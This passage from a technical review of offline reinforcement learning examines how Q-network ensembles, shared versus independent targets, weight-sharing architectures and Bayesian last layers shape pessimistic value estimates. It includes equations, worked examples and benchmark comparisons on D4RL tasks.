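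On medium hopper data, large batches gave poor results even with 50 critics. Nikulin and colleagues solved the task with 25 critics after adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network and here increased the penalty on unfamiliar actions. On medium halfcheetah data, the same addition made the policy too cautious and lowered its score by almost ten points. The right amount of pessimism thus depends on the task, and researchers find it by testing policies.

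### Keeping the policy near the data

Beeson and Montana combined an ensemble with behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to imitate recorded actions. Their policy maximises

min[ Q₁(s, π(s)), …, Q_N(s, π(s)) ] − λ · (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action recorded in state s and λ is the strength of the constraint. They first divide the Q-values by their average size, so that λ means roughly the same on different tasks. One version, TD3-BC-N, builds on TD3, another actor-critic algorithm that normally has two critics. The other, SAC-BC-N, builds on SAC.

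TD3-BC-N used ten critics on every task and the same λ for all datasets with the same body. It averaged 96.6 over 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 96.4 for SAC-N and 97.8 for EDAC. On six antmaze datasets it averaged 85.5, while TD3 with the same kind of constraint but only two critics had averaged 27.3. For antmaze, each TD3-BC-N critic trained on its own target, a choice discussed in the next section.

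TD3-BC-N trained in 0.9 hours and used 1.2 GB, compared with 49 hours and 3.5 GB for SAC-N with 500 critics on the same machine. Part of the time saving comes from training for fewer steps rather than from using fewer critics. SAC-BC-N with ten critics takes practically the same time per step as SAC-N with ten, but trains for one million steps instead of three.

The constraint keeps the policy near the recorded actions, so the policy rarely uses the estimates for other actions and has less need for a bound. Beeson and Montana argue that the constraint also increases the spread. They trained ensembles on the medium-expert hopper data with different values of N and λ, then drew 50,000 random actions and measured how far each was from the recorded one. The spread grew with this distance, and grew faster when λ was large. A small ensemble with a strong constraint could therefore impose as large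 a penalty as a big ensemble with a weak one. When N and λ were both large, the penalty became excessive and performance fell.

Beeson and Montana argue that a constrained policy exposes the critics to fewer unfamiliar actions, which makes their estimates for the rest more uncertain. This is plausible but imprecise, since the critics are fitted only to recorded actions and the policy's actions affect the fit only through the target. Whatever the cause, the spread for a given action depends on λ as well as on the data. Beeson and Montana compared spreads with distances and scores but not with the errors in the estimates, so their results do not show which λ gives a spread of the right size.

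The behavioural cloning constraint is a poor substitute for extra critics when the recorded actions are bad. On data from an untrained policy, TD3-BC-N scored 8.0 for hopper and 0.8 for walker2d, while SAC-N scored 31.3 and 21.7. Beeson and Montana left these datasets out of their main comparison because they considered them less relevant to practice. On halfcheetah, SAC-BC-N worked best with λ = 0, which removes the constraint and leaves SAC-N with ten critics and shorter training.

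### An ensemble for recorded actions only

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) goes further and never evaluates an unrecorded action during value learning. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of a good recorded action in each state, and uses V(s′) in the target instead of Q(s′, a′). A setting τ controls how good that action is. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much in V's loss as one that is too high by the same amount, and with τ = 0.99 it counts 99 times as much. A high τ moves V towards the value of the best recorded action, which helps when a dataset mixes good and bad behaviour.

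Overestimation can occur even here. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *ACTIVE* that V can copy early errors in Q, which TD updates then spread to other states. A high τ makes this worse. They trained five to seven V-networks and used the lowest estimate in the target. On a small antmaze with diverse data, learning stayed stable at τ = 0.99 with six V-networks, but the values grew out of control with only one.

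To separate the effect of uniform pessimism from that of pessimism that varies between states, they kept the single V-network and subtracted a constant, 20 or 40, from every target. The errors still accumulated, so on this dataset the disagreement among the V-networks contained information about where the estimates were wrong. This test shows that more directly than any of the SAC-N tests described above.

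The ensemble adds only about 16% to IQL's running time. But its bound covers the values of states under recorded behaviour, not those of new actions, and this limits its scores. On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion datasets, the better of the two ACTIVE versions averaged 86.0, against 93.4 for EDAC. Chen and colleagues suggest that generalising well may require evaluating actions outside the data. ACTIVE did better on D4RL's kitchen tasks, in which a robot arm completes a series of household chores. It scored 67 to 74, while SAC-N with 20 or 40 critics diverged and scored 0 on all three datasets.

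The table shows how many ensemble members each method used on medium hopper data, which required the largest ensembles. For ACTIVE, the members are V-networks.

| Method | Members, medium hopper | Score, medium hopper | Average, nine datasets | How it manages with this number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 0.8 | 10.5 | It doesn't |
| SAC-N | 500 | 100.3 | 92.6 | Deep minimum over many critics |
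| EDAC | 50 | 101.6 | 93.4 | Pushes the critics' gradients apart |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 100.7 | 93.4 | Spread grows sooner; layer normalisation |
| TD3-BC-N | 10 | 101.5 | 92.2 | Policy stays near recorded actions |
| ACTIVE | 5 | 86.1 | 86.0 | Evaluates recorded actions only |

### Ensemble sizes in 2026

Most current offline methods use far fewer critics than SAC-N, and many keep the two that TD3 made standard in 2018. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a single-critic method. It also removed the second critic from two strong recent methods, FQL and ReBRAC, and both got worse on the two tasks tested, a large ant maze and an object-manipulation task. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses four critics, but its final scores on two halfcheetah datasets were about the same with two. SAC-N needed the fewest critics on halfcheetah, so this test would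 not reveal a problem like the one on hopper.

Larger ensembles are still in use. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAC-N as often needing many critics for stable performance and presents EDAC as the remedy. *DF-ExpEnse* (2026), which improves an already trained policy through further practice, uses ten critics on all tasks but one. The exception is a walker task, on which the baseline seemed to collapse when the number of critics rose from two to ten with its other settings unchanged. Adding critics can therefore hurt an algorithm that takes their minimum.

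Newer methods do not necessarily score higher on D4RL's locomotion tasks than the large ensembles of 2021. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) modify the target of TD3 with behavioural cloning by subtracting a multiple of the spread of the critics' estimates from their minimum. This makes the target more pessimistic without adding critics. On medium data, the best multiplier gave scores of 93.2 for hopper, 57.3 for halfcheetah and 87.0 for walker2d, compared with 100.3, 67.5 and 87.9 for SAC-N. Soffair and Katz report the best score reached during each run, which favours their method, although they trained for a third as many steps. The highest locomotion average in Beeson and Montana's tables is 100.4 over 12 datasets, from RORL, a 2022 method that uses ten critics and extensive tuning for each dataset.

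Soffair and Katz also report that their penalty made the critics disagree less during training, which they interpret as reduced uncertainty. But the penalised and unpenalised critics learned from the same data, so the penalty cannot have added information about unfamiliar actions. The critics may have become more accurate, or they may have settled on the same wrong values. Benchmark scores can also improve whether the spread of the critics' estimates grows or shrinks. Beeson and Montana obtained good scores with a constraint that increased the spread for random actions, while Soffair and Katz improved their scores as the spread shrank.

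## Can the members share their targets or their weights?

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics on one shared target. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue that this corrupts the lower bound and propose a method in which every Q-network learns from its own target. They also tested whether the networks can share most of their weights, which would let a large ensemble use little more compute than a single network. On the antmaze tasks, sharing targets failed completely, and sharing weights failed for most settings.

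Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) trains a policy to maximise the lower confidence bound m − βσ, with β set to 4 or 8. For normally distributed values, a bound four standard deviations below the mean would fail about once in 30,000 cases, so β is tuned here rather than chosen to give a particular probability. An optional term modelled on CQL, with weight α, lowers the value estimates for the policy's actions and raises those for recorded actions.

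### Where the penalty enters

With independent targets, member i learns from its own estimate of the next state:

yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

With shared pessimistic targets, all members learn from the same lower bound:

y = r + γ[ m(s′, a′) − σ(s′, a′) ]

In both cases the final bound is m − σ, if β is 1.

In the chain of states from the first section, independent targets passed the members' disagreement about the third state back to the second as a standard deviation of 0.7. With a shared target, all members learn the same number for the second state, so if the members are tables, their spread there is zero. The shared target is itself lower by 0.7, so both methods give the same lower bound. But the value of the second state is still uncertain, so the spread from shared targets does not estimate the total uncertainty about a value.

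The bounds from shared and independent targets can differ when the model generalises between states and actions. Suppose a model fits a straight line through recorded pairs at positions 1 and 2 and extends it to an unrecorded pair at position 0, where its estimate is twice the first target minus the second. Suppose also that the members' own targets for the two recorded pairs have standard deviations of 1 and 3. Shared pessimism lowers the first target by 1 and the second by 3, which changes the estimate at position 0 by −2 + 3 = +1. The members all fit the same line, so there is no spread to subtract, and the intended penalty raises the estimate. With independent targets, if the errors in the two targets are also independent, the members' estimates at position 0 would have a standard deviation of 3.6, and the bound would be 3.6 below the mean.

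### The theorem

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result for infinitely wide networks and a fixed policy. Let X be the recorded state-action pairs, R their rewards, and X′ the pairs that follow them, each made up of a next state and the policy's action there. A matrix C holds the weight that each recorded target has in the prediction for each pair in X′. These weights can be negative, as in the straight-line example. After a round of training, member i predicts

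Qᵢ(X′) = C yᵢ + uᵢ

where uᵢ is the part of its random starting values that fitting the data does not remove.

With independent targets, yᵢ contains the member's own previous predictions. Repeating the update many times gives

Qᵢ(X′) = B(CR + uᵢ), with B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

The matrix B passes values back along the recorded trajectories. The series converges if γ times the norm of C is less than 1, which the theorem assumes. Each member's deviation uᵢ passes through B first, and only then does the method take the standard deviation. With shared targets the order is reversed:

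- independent targets: penalty = √E[ (B uᵢ)² ]
- shared targets: penalty = B √E[ uᵢ² ]

The first penalty can't be negative because it is a standard deviation, but the second can be negative for some pairs because it multiplies a list of standard deviations by a matrix that may have negative entries.

The shared penalty can also be much too large. If all entries of B are positive, it is at least as large as the independent penalty, because it adds standard deviations and so doesn't let errors of opposite sign cancel. For example, if every step of a long trajectory adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and γ is 0.99, the independent penalty approaches 7.1 and the shared penalty approaches 100. If the errors at all steps were perfectly correlated, both would be 100.

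To show that bonuses occur, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated small random problems with linear models. States and actions had 30 dimensions each, γ was 0.5, and each dataset held five episodes of five steps. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the series would diverge. In 221 of the runs, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one state-action pair. The flaw is therefore easy to produce, but the simulations don't show how often it occurs in robot control. The simulated states were pure noise, the datasets had only 25 transitions, and a run counted even if 24 of the 25 pairs had a proper penalty.

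Shared targets did better on a second toy problem, in which an agent moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right end. The policy always steps to the right, and the dataset has no transitions in the middle third. The value should be uncertain in the gap and everywhere to its left, because the policy must cross the gap from there, but it should not be uncertain to the right. An ensemble of 64 small networks with independent targets produced this pattern, and shared targets gave nearly the same lower bound.

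Real networks also do not always behave like the theorem's idealised ones. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened their networks from 32 to 32,768 units under the weight scaling that the theorem assumes, the spread became very small and lost its useful pattern. The pattern remained under a different scaling, which lets very wide networks learn features from the data.

### Shared targets on the benchmarks

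Ghasemipour and colleagues compared MSG with two versions that differ from it by two lines of code. Both give the members a shared target, one using their lower confidence bound and the other their minimum. Both failed completely on the medium and large antmaze tasks with either 4 or 64 members. On the Gym locomotion tasks with 4 members, the shared lower bound did worse than a single network, while the shared minimum did as well as MSG. Ghasemipour and colleagues report that increasing the ensemble to 64 members greatly reduced the shared minimum's performance on 7 of the 12 locomotion datasets but did not change MSG's.

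These scores do not show whether the shared bounds were too high or too low. In *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023), Wen, Yu and colleagues attribute the failure of shared targets on antmaze to excessive pessimism, which differs from MSG's explanation. They use ten members, with a shared minimum for locomotion and independent targets for antmaze. The locomotion result fits their explanation, because going from 4 to 64 members lowers the average minimum from 1.03σ to 2.35σ below the mean. The theorem allows both kinds of error, and comparing estimated values with actual returns on antmaze would show which one occurred. Beeson and Montana also gave each critic its own target on antmaze, so three groups have now chosen independent targets for these tasks.

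Sharing predictions among ensemble members can reduce coverage. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested five networks that predict the movements of a four-legged robot one step at a time. These networks are not value functions, but they too feed their own predictions back in as inputs. The released software gives every member the ensemble's mean prediction as its next input. After 100 steps, the true state lay within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, against 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. When each member continued from its own predictions instead, coverage rose to 33%. Independence recovered part of the missing spread, but the interval was still far too narrow. The test covers one robot, one gait and one dataset.

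### Four members against sixty-four

Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned MSG separately for each antmaze dataset and each ensemble size, trying eight combinations of α and β with five training runs each. The table gives the best results alongside the published scores of IQL, the strongest earlier method they considered.

| Antmaze dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze (smallest maze) | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
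| umaze-diverse | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| medium-play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| medium-diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| large-play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| large-diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Four members were enough to beat IQL everywhere, and in the smallest maze they did as well as 64. In the large maze they scored 26 points lower than 64 members on the play data and 13 points lower on the diverse data. If the reported margins are standard deviations over the five runs, these gaps are about 3.5 and 1.9 standard errors, so the second is less certain. Small ensembles were also more sensitive to α and β, especially in the large maze, and offline users can't tune these settings by testing policies.

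This comparison separates accuracy from pessimism better than SAC-N's results did, because MSG subtracts a fixed multiple of the spread, so its penalty hardly depends on N. (The spread of four members averages 8 to 20% too low, depending on how the software computes it.) On large-diverse, both ensemble sizes also had the same best settings, β = 8 and α = 0.1, so the gain there probably came mostly from accuracy.

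Sampling error is large enough to explain it. With four members, 90% of estimated spreads lie between 0.34σ and 1.61σ, and with 64 members between 0.85σ and 1.14σ. Multiplying the spread by β = 8 gives a penalty with a standard error of about 3.1σ with four members and 0.7σ with 64. On large-play, the best four-member version used the smaller β and a fairly strong CQL term, while the best 64-member version used β = 8 and no CQL term.

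Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trend with a different kind of policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random vector. They kept MSG's independent targets. Their average antmaze score was 56.1 with one network, 74.0 with four and 85.2 with 64. MSG's average over the six rows of the table is 74.4 with four members and 83.6 with 64.

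Going from 4 to 64 members brought no visible gain on Gym locomotion. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that these datasets are so uniform that learning from them resembles imitation. They also found that MSG can need the CQL term on hopper and walker2d, where small deviations from the recorded behaviour can hurt performance. Like Beeson and Montana's imitation constraint, the term makes the method less dependent on the ensemble. Neither result shows that four members measure uncertainty well on these tasks.

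### Three ways to share weights

Training 64 separate networks is practical when each is small. Ghasemipour and colleagues used networks with three layers of 256 units, and all 64 fit on one graphics card. On another benchmark, RL Unplugged, earlier methods had used networks about 60 times larger, and 64 of those would have required many devices. MSG with its small networks matched or beat the earlier methods on every task there except a running humanoid, which seemed to need the larger networks.

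They therefore tested three designs from image classification that imitate an ensemble within one network:

- A multi-head network shares all its layers except the last, which produces N estimates instead of one. The bootstrapped DQN has the same basic structure.
- A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network also shares its middle layers, but it receives N copies of the input side by side and returns N estimates. In the original training method each copy holds a different example, so that the network develops N partly separate paths.
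- BatchEnsemble gives all members a common weight matrix W in each layer, and each member i rescales its rows and columns with two vectors of its own, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's weights are Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ), where ∘ multiplies matching entries.

BatchEnsemble saves a lot of memory. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so 64 separate copies have about 4.2 million. BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix and 512 numbers per member, about 98,000 in total. It saves less time, because training the policy still requires a separate pass through the network for every member.

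Ghasemipour and colleagues measured training steps per second on an Nvidia P100 card, relative to a single Q-network:

| Design | Speed with 4 members | Speed with 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Sharing weights saves little time with four members, because four separate networks run at about two thirds of the speed of one. They also run at more than twice the speed of CQL. With 64 members, a multi-head network is eight times as fast as separate networks.

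On Gym locomotion with four members, all three designs were competitive with established methods, and BatchEnsemble did best. On the medium and large antmaze tasks, they were very unreliable with both 4 and 64 members, failing for most combinations of α and β. Each combination had only two training runs, too few to rank the three designs, but the contrast with separate networks was clear.

### Why members with shared weights may agree too much

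In a multi-head network, every head receives the same features. If the shared layers give an unfamiliar action almost the same features as a recorded one, each head will assign the two actions almost the same value, however many heads there are. Singh makes the same point about the robot model, whose five members share most of their layers and can disagree only about what those layers pass on. Sharing layers can also help an agent that is able to explore. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) reports that it makes the heads of a bootstrapped DQN less diverse but can help them learn, since they build up common features. The reduced diversity is a greater problem for an offline agent that needs an accurate spread.

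For BatchEnsemble, the best evidence comes from image classifiers. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained four members on photographs of objects and tested them on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of the training categories. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all members give the same probabilities. It was 0.277 for four separate networks and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. BatchEnsemble was also no better than a single network at recognising that the house numbers were unfamiliar. It used a quarter of the weights of the four separate networks but saved little training time, taking 61 minutes against their 75. A single network took 15 minutes.

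In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weight matrices pointed in almost exactly the same direction after training, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the initial rᵢ and sᵢ vectors from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which should give an average starting similarity of about 0.64. Training therefore appears to have made the members more similar.

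This may be what went wrong on antmaze, but the link is untested. Zamyatin and colleagues did not train value functions, and they note that BatchEnsemble did better in earlier experiments, which used larger networks and longer training.

### The Rank-One MIMO Q-network

Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about shared weights. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they claim that their network can quantify uncertainty as well as a set of separate networks, using only slightly more computing resources than a single network. Although it is called a MIMO network, it is built from BatchEnsemble layers, in which all members share a matrix and each member has two vectors of its own. They chose this design partly because of reports that ordinary MIMO networks do not work well with more than two members.

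Unlike in the classifiers of Zamyatin and colleagues, each vector starts as a random series of +1s and −1s, so two members' weights have an average cosine similarity of zero at the start instead of 0.64. This does not guarantee that the weights stay different during training.

The rest of the algorithm resembles SAC-N, including the shared minimum target. An extra term makes the policy more likely to choose recorded actions, and the policy trains half as often as the Q-network. The ensemble has K members, where K is between 2 and 20.

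Nguyen and colleagues report an average of 83.6 over 15 locomotion datasets, against 71.2 for EDAC. This comparison favors their method because they gave EDAC only ten critics on every task, while An and colleagues had needed 50 for hopper. With ten, EDAC scored 58.1 on medium-expert hopper data. On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, the Rank-One network averages 93.6, about the same as EDAC's 93.4 with its intended number of critics. Matching that score with at most 20 members in a single network is still a considerable saving.

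On medium hopper data, with a Tesla V100 card, the method took 17.8 seconds per 1,000 steps and used 0.97 GB of memory. CQL took 32.4 seconds and used 1.4 GB. PBRL, which trains separate Q-networks and penalises unfamiliar actions that it samples during training, took 103 seconds and used 1.8 GB. The method is faster partly because it trains the policy less often and does not sample unfamiliar actions, so these times do not isolate the effect of sharing weights. Comparing it with the same algorithm using the same number of separate networks would isolate that effect.

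The method is very sensitive to K, as a test on medium-expert walker2d data shows:

| Members K | Score | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 300 billion |
| 5 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 23 | −5 million |
| 20 | 0.4 | −2 trillion |

Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that K controls pessimism. But for normally distributed values, going from 10 to 15 members lowers the expected minimum only from 1.54σ to 1.74σ below the mean. That change alone cannot turn an estimate of 373 into −5 million. The shared target must be feeding the penalty back into training, so that each round lowers the targets for the next. SAC-N used 20 separate critics on the same task without such a collapse, which suggests that shared weights make the feedback worse, although the two algorithms differ in other ways.

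The direct evidence about uncertainty is a single illustration, in which Nguyen and colleagues fitted an ensemble to a wavy curve on inputs between −7 and 7. The members' predictions diverged outside that range, so members can disagree about unfamiliar inputs. However, the labels were fixed numbers rather than TD targets, and a plot of one curve does not measure coverage.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test the network on antmaze, where the weight-sharing designs had failed. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024), which combines an ensemble with Bayesian networks, covers the small and medium mazes but not the large one. On locomotion, Nguyen and colleagues' results agree with those of Ghasemipour and colleagues, who had also found that BatchEnsemble worked there. The disagreement is about whether members that share weights can replace separate networks on harder tasks.

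An experiment on the two large antmaze datasets could show whether shared targets or shared weights cause the Rank-One layers to fail. It would test shared and independent targets with both shared and separate weights, using the random-sign vectors for the shared-weight versions. All four combinations would have the same number of members, the same tuning and at least five training runs each. If the Rank-One layers worked with independent targets but not with shared ones, the shared targets would be the cause. If they failed with both while separate networks succeeded with independent targets, the cause would be the shared weights. Because the scores do not measure calibration, the experimenters should also fix one policy, compare each version's spread on unrecorded actions with that of 64 separate networks, and check the bounds against actual returns.

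## How does a Bayesian last layer produce many value estimates from one network?

A multi-head network trains N last layers on one shared set of features. A Bayesian last layer replaces them with a probability distribution over last layers, computed from the data by a formula. A program can draw any number of last layers from this distribution, and each gives a complete value function. The earlier layers keep fixed weights.

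Limiting the distribution to the last layer is a compromise. In *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models*, Johnson, de Vries and colleagues (2025) explain that the computation is intractable with normal distributions over all of a network's weights but manageable with a distribution over only a linear last layer.

### From features to a spread

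Let the features ψ(s, a) be the d outputs of the last hidden layer. The value estimate is a weighted sum of these features, Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a). Suppose for now that the features are fixed, and that each training label y is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation ν. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each w by the probability of the labels given that w. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the product is

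−Σ (yᵢ − w · ψᵢ)² / 2ν² − |w|² / 2ρ²

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is also a normal distribution. Completing the square gives its mean μ and covariance S:

Λ = Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ + λI, with λ = ν²/ρ²

μ = Λ⁻¹ Σ ψᵢyᵢ

S = ν²Λ⁻¹

The matrix Λ adds up the products of the features over all recorded pairs, plus a prior term. The value of a pair with features ψ then has a mean of μ · ψ and a spread of

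σ = ν √(ψᵀΛ⁻¹ψ)

The labels affect the mean of the value estimates but not their spread, so surprising rewards do not widen the bound. The same is true of the ensembles of infinitely wide networks that Zanger and colleagues analysed.

For example, suppose ν = ρ = 1 and each pair has two features. The data contain 100 pairs with features (1, 0) and one pair with features (0, 1), so Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 2. The spread is 1/√101, or about 0.10, for the first kind of pair and 1/√2, or about 0.71, for the second. With no data, both would be 1. A new pair with features (1, 1) has a spread of √(1/101 + 1/2), which is also about 0.71, because almost all of its uncertainty comes from the rarely seen feature.

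The prior also affects the mean. If all 101 labels are 10, the two value estimates are 9.9 and 5, since a single observation moves the second weight only halfway from 0 to 10. This pull toward 0 is cautious when values are positive. If all the labels are −10, however, the second estimate is −5 and its 90% lower bound is −5.9, far above the only label for that weight. A prior standard deviation of 1 is too small for weights of that size, and the formula does not account for this mismatch.

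The prior term gives the Bayesian posterior a positive spread in every direction of the 256-dimensional feature space, and the spread becomes narrow only where data accumulate. But five ensemble members that share these features agree exactly along at least 252 directions, however little data there is. The Bayesian formula also gives σ exactly, without the sampling error of a spread computed from five networks.

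### What a sample costs

To sample the last layer's weights w, the program factorises their covariance as S = LLᵀ, draws a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers, and sets w = μ + Lz. It uses the same w for every state and action, so each sample gives a consistent value function. An agent could follow one such function for a whole episode, as the bootstrapped DQN agent follows one head.

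A Q-network for the hopper with three layers of 256 units has about 135,000 weights. Each additional ensemble member needs memory for that many weights and about as many multiplications for every state-action pair. Once the network has computed the features, each additional posterior sample needs only 256 numbers and 256 multiplications per pair, about one five-hundredth as much. The covariance must also be stored, but its size does not depend on the number of samples. It has about 33,000 distinct entries, a quarter of the number of weights in the network. Computing w from z takes about 33,000 multiplications, but this can be done once for all pairs in a training batch.

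In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) found that adding a Bayesian last layer to a large image classifier raised the time per training batch by 5%, from 0.321 to 0.338 seconds. The percentage increase could be higher for a Q-network because its hidden layers are much smaller. On the hopper network, computing ψᵀSψ takes up to 65,000 multiplications, half as many as the rest of the network.

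*Diverse Randomized Value Functions* describes two ways to compute a lower bound on a value. One subtracts a multiple of the exact spread from the mean and requires no samples. The other draws several values and takes the lowest. The algorithm uses the lowest value because this is easy to extend to several networks. As in an ensemble, the minimum is noisy and becomes more pessimistic with more draws.

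Samples are more useful for classifiers, which use a nonlinear function to convert their outputs into probabilities, so the average probability has no exact formula. The software library described in *probly* (2026) draws 100 samples from a single pass through the network to estimate it.

### The guarantee for linear values

The formula for the spread also appears in pessimistic value iteration, an offline algorithm that Jin and colleagues analysed in 2021. It works backwards from the last step of a fixed-length episode, and at each step it fits the values by linear regression and subtracts a penalty based on √(ψᵀΛ⁻¹ψ). *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* proves that, with unit noise, this expression equals the posterior standard deviation. They are equal because Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space, and the error of a regression estimate shrinks as that amount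 grows.

The guarantee assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of known features ψ. The expected target is then linear in ψ whatever values the next states have, so the regression can represent it exactly.

The proof requires a penalty that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error of the one-step estimate at every state-action pair. Subtracting it then gives an estimate that is never too high, and is too low by at most twice the penalty. The learned policy's loss compared with the best policy is therefore at most a constant times the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. In the two-feature example, the penalties add up to 1.0 over ten steps through well-recorded pairs and 7.1 over ten steps through the other kind. The data don't need to cover actions that the best policy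 never takes.

The matching formulas do not determine how large the multiplier β should be. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* states the result for a penalty of exactly one standard deviation. Under the Bayesian model's assumptions, this result cannot hold with high probability, because a normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time at any single pair.

A lower bound that holds for every pair at once 90% of the time needs a larger multiplier β than the 1.28 that is enough for a single pair. If ψ can point in any direction, the largest ratio of error to spread is the square root of a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, so β must be 2.1 with two features and 17 with 256. The value of 17 is a worst case, since a robot's actions reach only some of those directions. But a policy that searches for the highest lower bound will tend to find pairs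 where the error is large compared with the spread.

### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, training determines the features, and the posterior leaves out any uncertainty about them. Two networks could fit the data equally well with different features and disagree elsewhere. Samples from one last layer miss this disagreement, which separate ensemble members reveal. If the network gives an unfamiliar action the same features as a familiar one, the value estimates for both have the same small spread, as in a multi-head network. The features also change during training, so a sum Λ built from old features goes out of date.

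*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds that a normally distributed output can't represent skewed or heavy-tailed uncertainty. This could matter on antmaze. If the data do not show whether a corridor is open, the value of entering it might be either 0 or 0.5, but a normal distribution would put much of its probability on values around 0.25 and some on impossible negative values.

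The labels cause a different problem because each TD target contains the network's own estimate of the next state's value. If 100 recorded transitions lead to the same next state, their targets share the error in that estimate, and averaging does not reduce it. The formula still treats them as independent measurements and divides the uncertainty by about ten.

In the chain of states from the first section, the policy switches in the third state to an action b that the data do not contain. Suppose each state-action pair has its own feature, ν and ρ are 1, and the data contain action a 100 times in the second state. The last layer then gives a spread of 1 for b and 0.10 for a. But the value of a depends on the value of b, and with γ = 0.7 its total uncertainty is about 0.7. The last layer's spread for a is about seven times too small because it includes only the error of the current regression,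 not the error in the targets.

Pessimistic value iteration lowers the targets, as with the shared targets in the previous section, so its bound accounts for uncertainty at later steps, though its spread does not. If β is 1, its final estimate for a would be about 0.8 below the mean, because the penalty of 1 for b contributes 0.7 and the penalty for a contributes 0.1.

### Closed-form, variational and Laplace fitting

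*Closed-form fitting* computes Λ and μ directly from the data. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) does this in an agent that chooses from a list of actions. Each action has its own weight vector, which is applied to features of the state, and Bayesian linear regression gives a posterior for each vector. The agent draws one weight vector per action from these posteriors and takes the action with the highest resulting value. The rest of training follows double DQN, a standard variant of the deep Q-network.

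*Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested replacing the posterior update with maximum-likelihood estimates of the mean and covariance, which are faster to compute. The agent learned but did not perform very well.

An exact posterior requires a pass over the whole dataset whenever the features change. At one second per pass, repeating this after each of three million training steps would add 35 days. Programs therefore have to refit the layer less often and use an outdated posterior in between.

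*Variational fitting* avoids the full pass by treating μ and S as trainable parameters. Harrison and colleagues maximise the following objective, here for n labels:

average over the data of [ log N(y; μ · ψ, ν²) − ψᵀSψ / 2ν² ] − KL / n

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises a wide spread at recorded inputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. The KL term stops the spread from shrinking to zero. Each training step can estimate the objective from a small batch, and the hidden layers can train at the same time.

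A *Laplace approximation* is fitted after ordinary training. It centres a normal distribution on the trained last-layer weights and derives the covariance from the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. This takes one pass over the data and one matrix inversion. The resulting spread is not available during training, so it cannot be used to make the TD targets pessimistic.

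For a squared loss, all three methods give the same covariance if they use the same features, noise and prior. The curvature of the loss is Σψᵢψᵢᵀ/ν² + I/ρ², and its inverse is S. Setting the derivative of the variational objective with respect to S to zero gives the same matrix. In practice, the results differ because of how the features are trained, how often the program updates the posterior, and whether the optimiser reaches the best S.

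The choice of optimiser can also matter. Harrison and colleagues trained their layers with momentum SGD and with AdamW. Both optimisers worked, but they gave different uncertainty estimates far from the data, where an offline agent most needs the bound.

### What a diagonal covariance discards

A diagonal covariance stores one variance per weight and omits the correlations between weights. For 256 features, this reduces the number of entries from 33,000 to 256, but it can remove the information that distinguishes unfamiliar pairs from familiar ones.

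Suppose the data contain only 100 pairs, all with features (1, 1), and ν and ρ again equal 1. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. The exact spread is 0.10 for a recorded pair and 0.71 for an unfamiliar pair with features (1, 0). The best diagonal covariance under the variational objective gives each weight a variance of 1/101. The spread is then 0.14 for the recorded pair and 0.10 for the unfamiliar one, so the recorded pair wrongly appears more uncertain. Keeping each weight's exact variance and dropping only the correlation gives the correct spread of 0.71 for the unfamiliar pair, but the recorded pair's spread becomes 1.0, which is ten times too wide.

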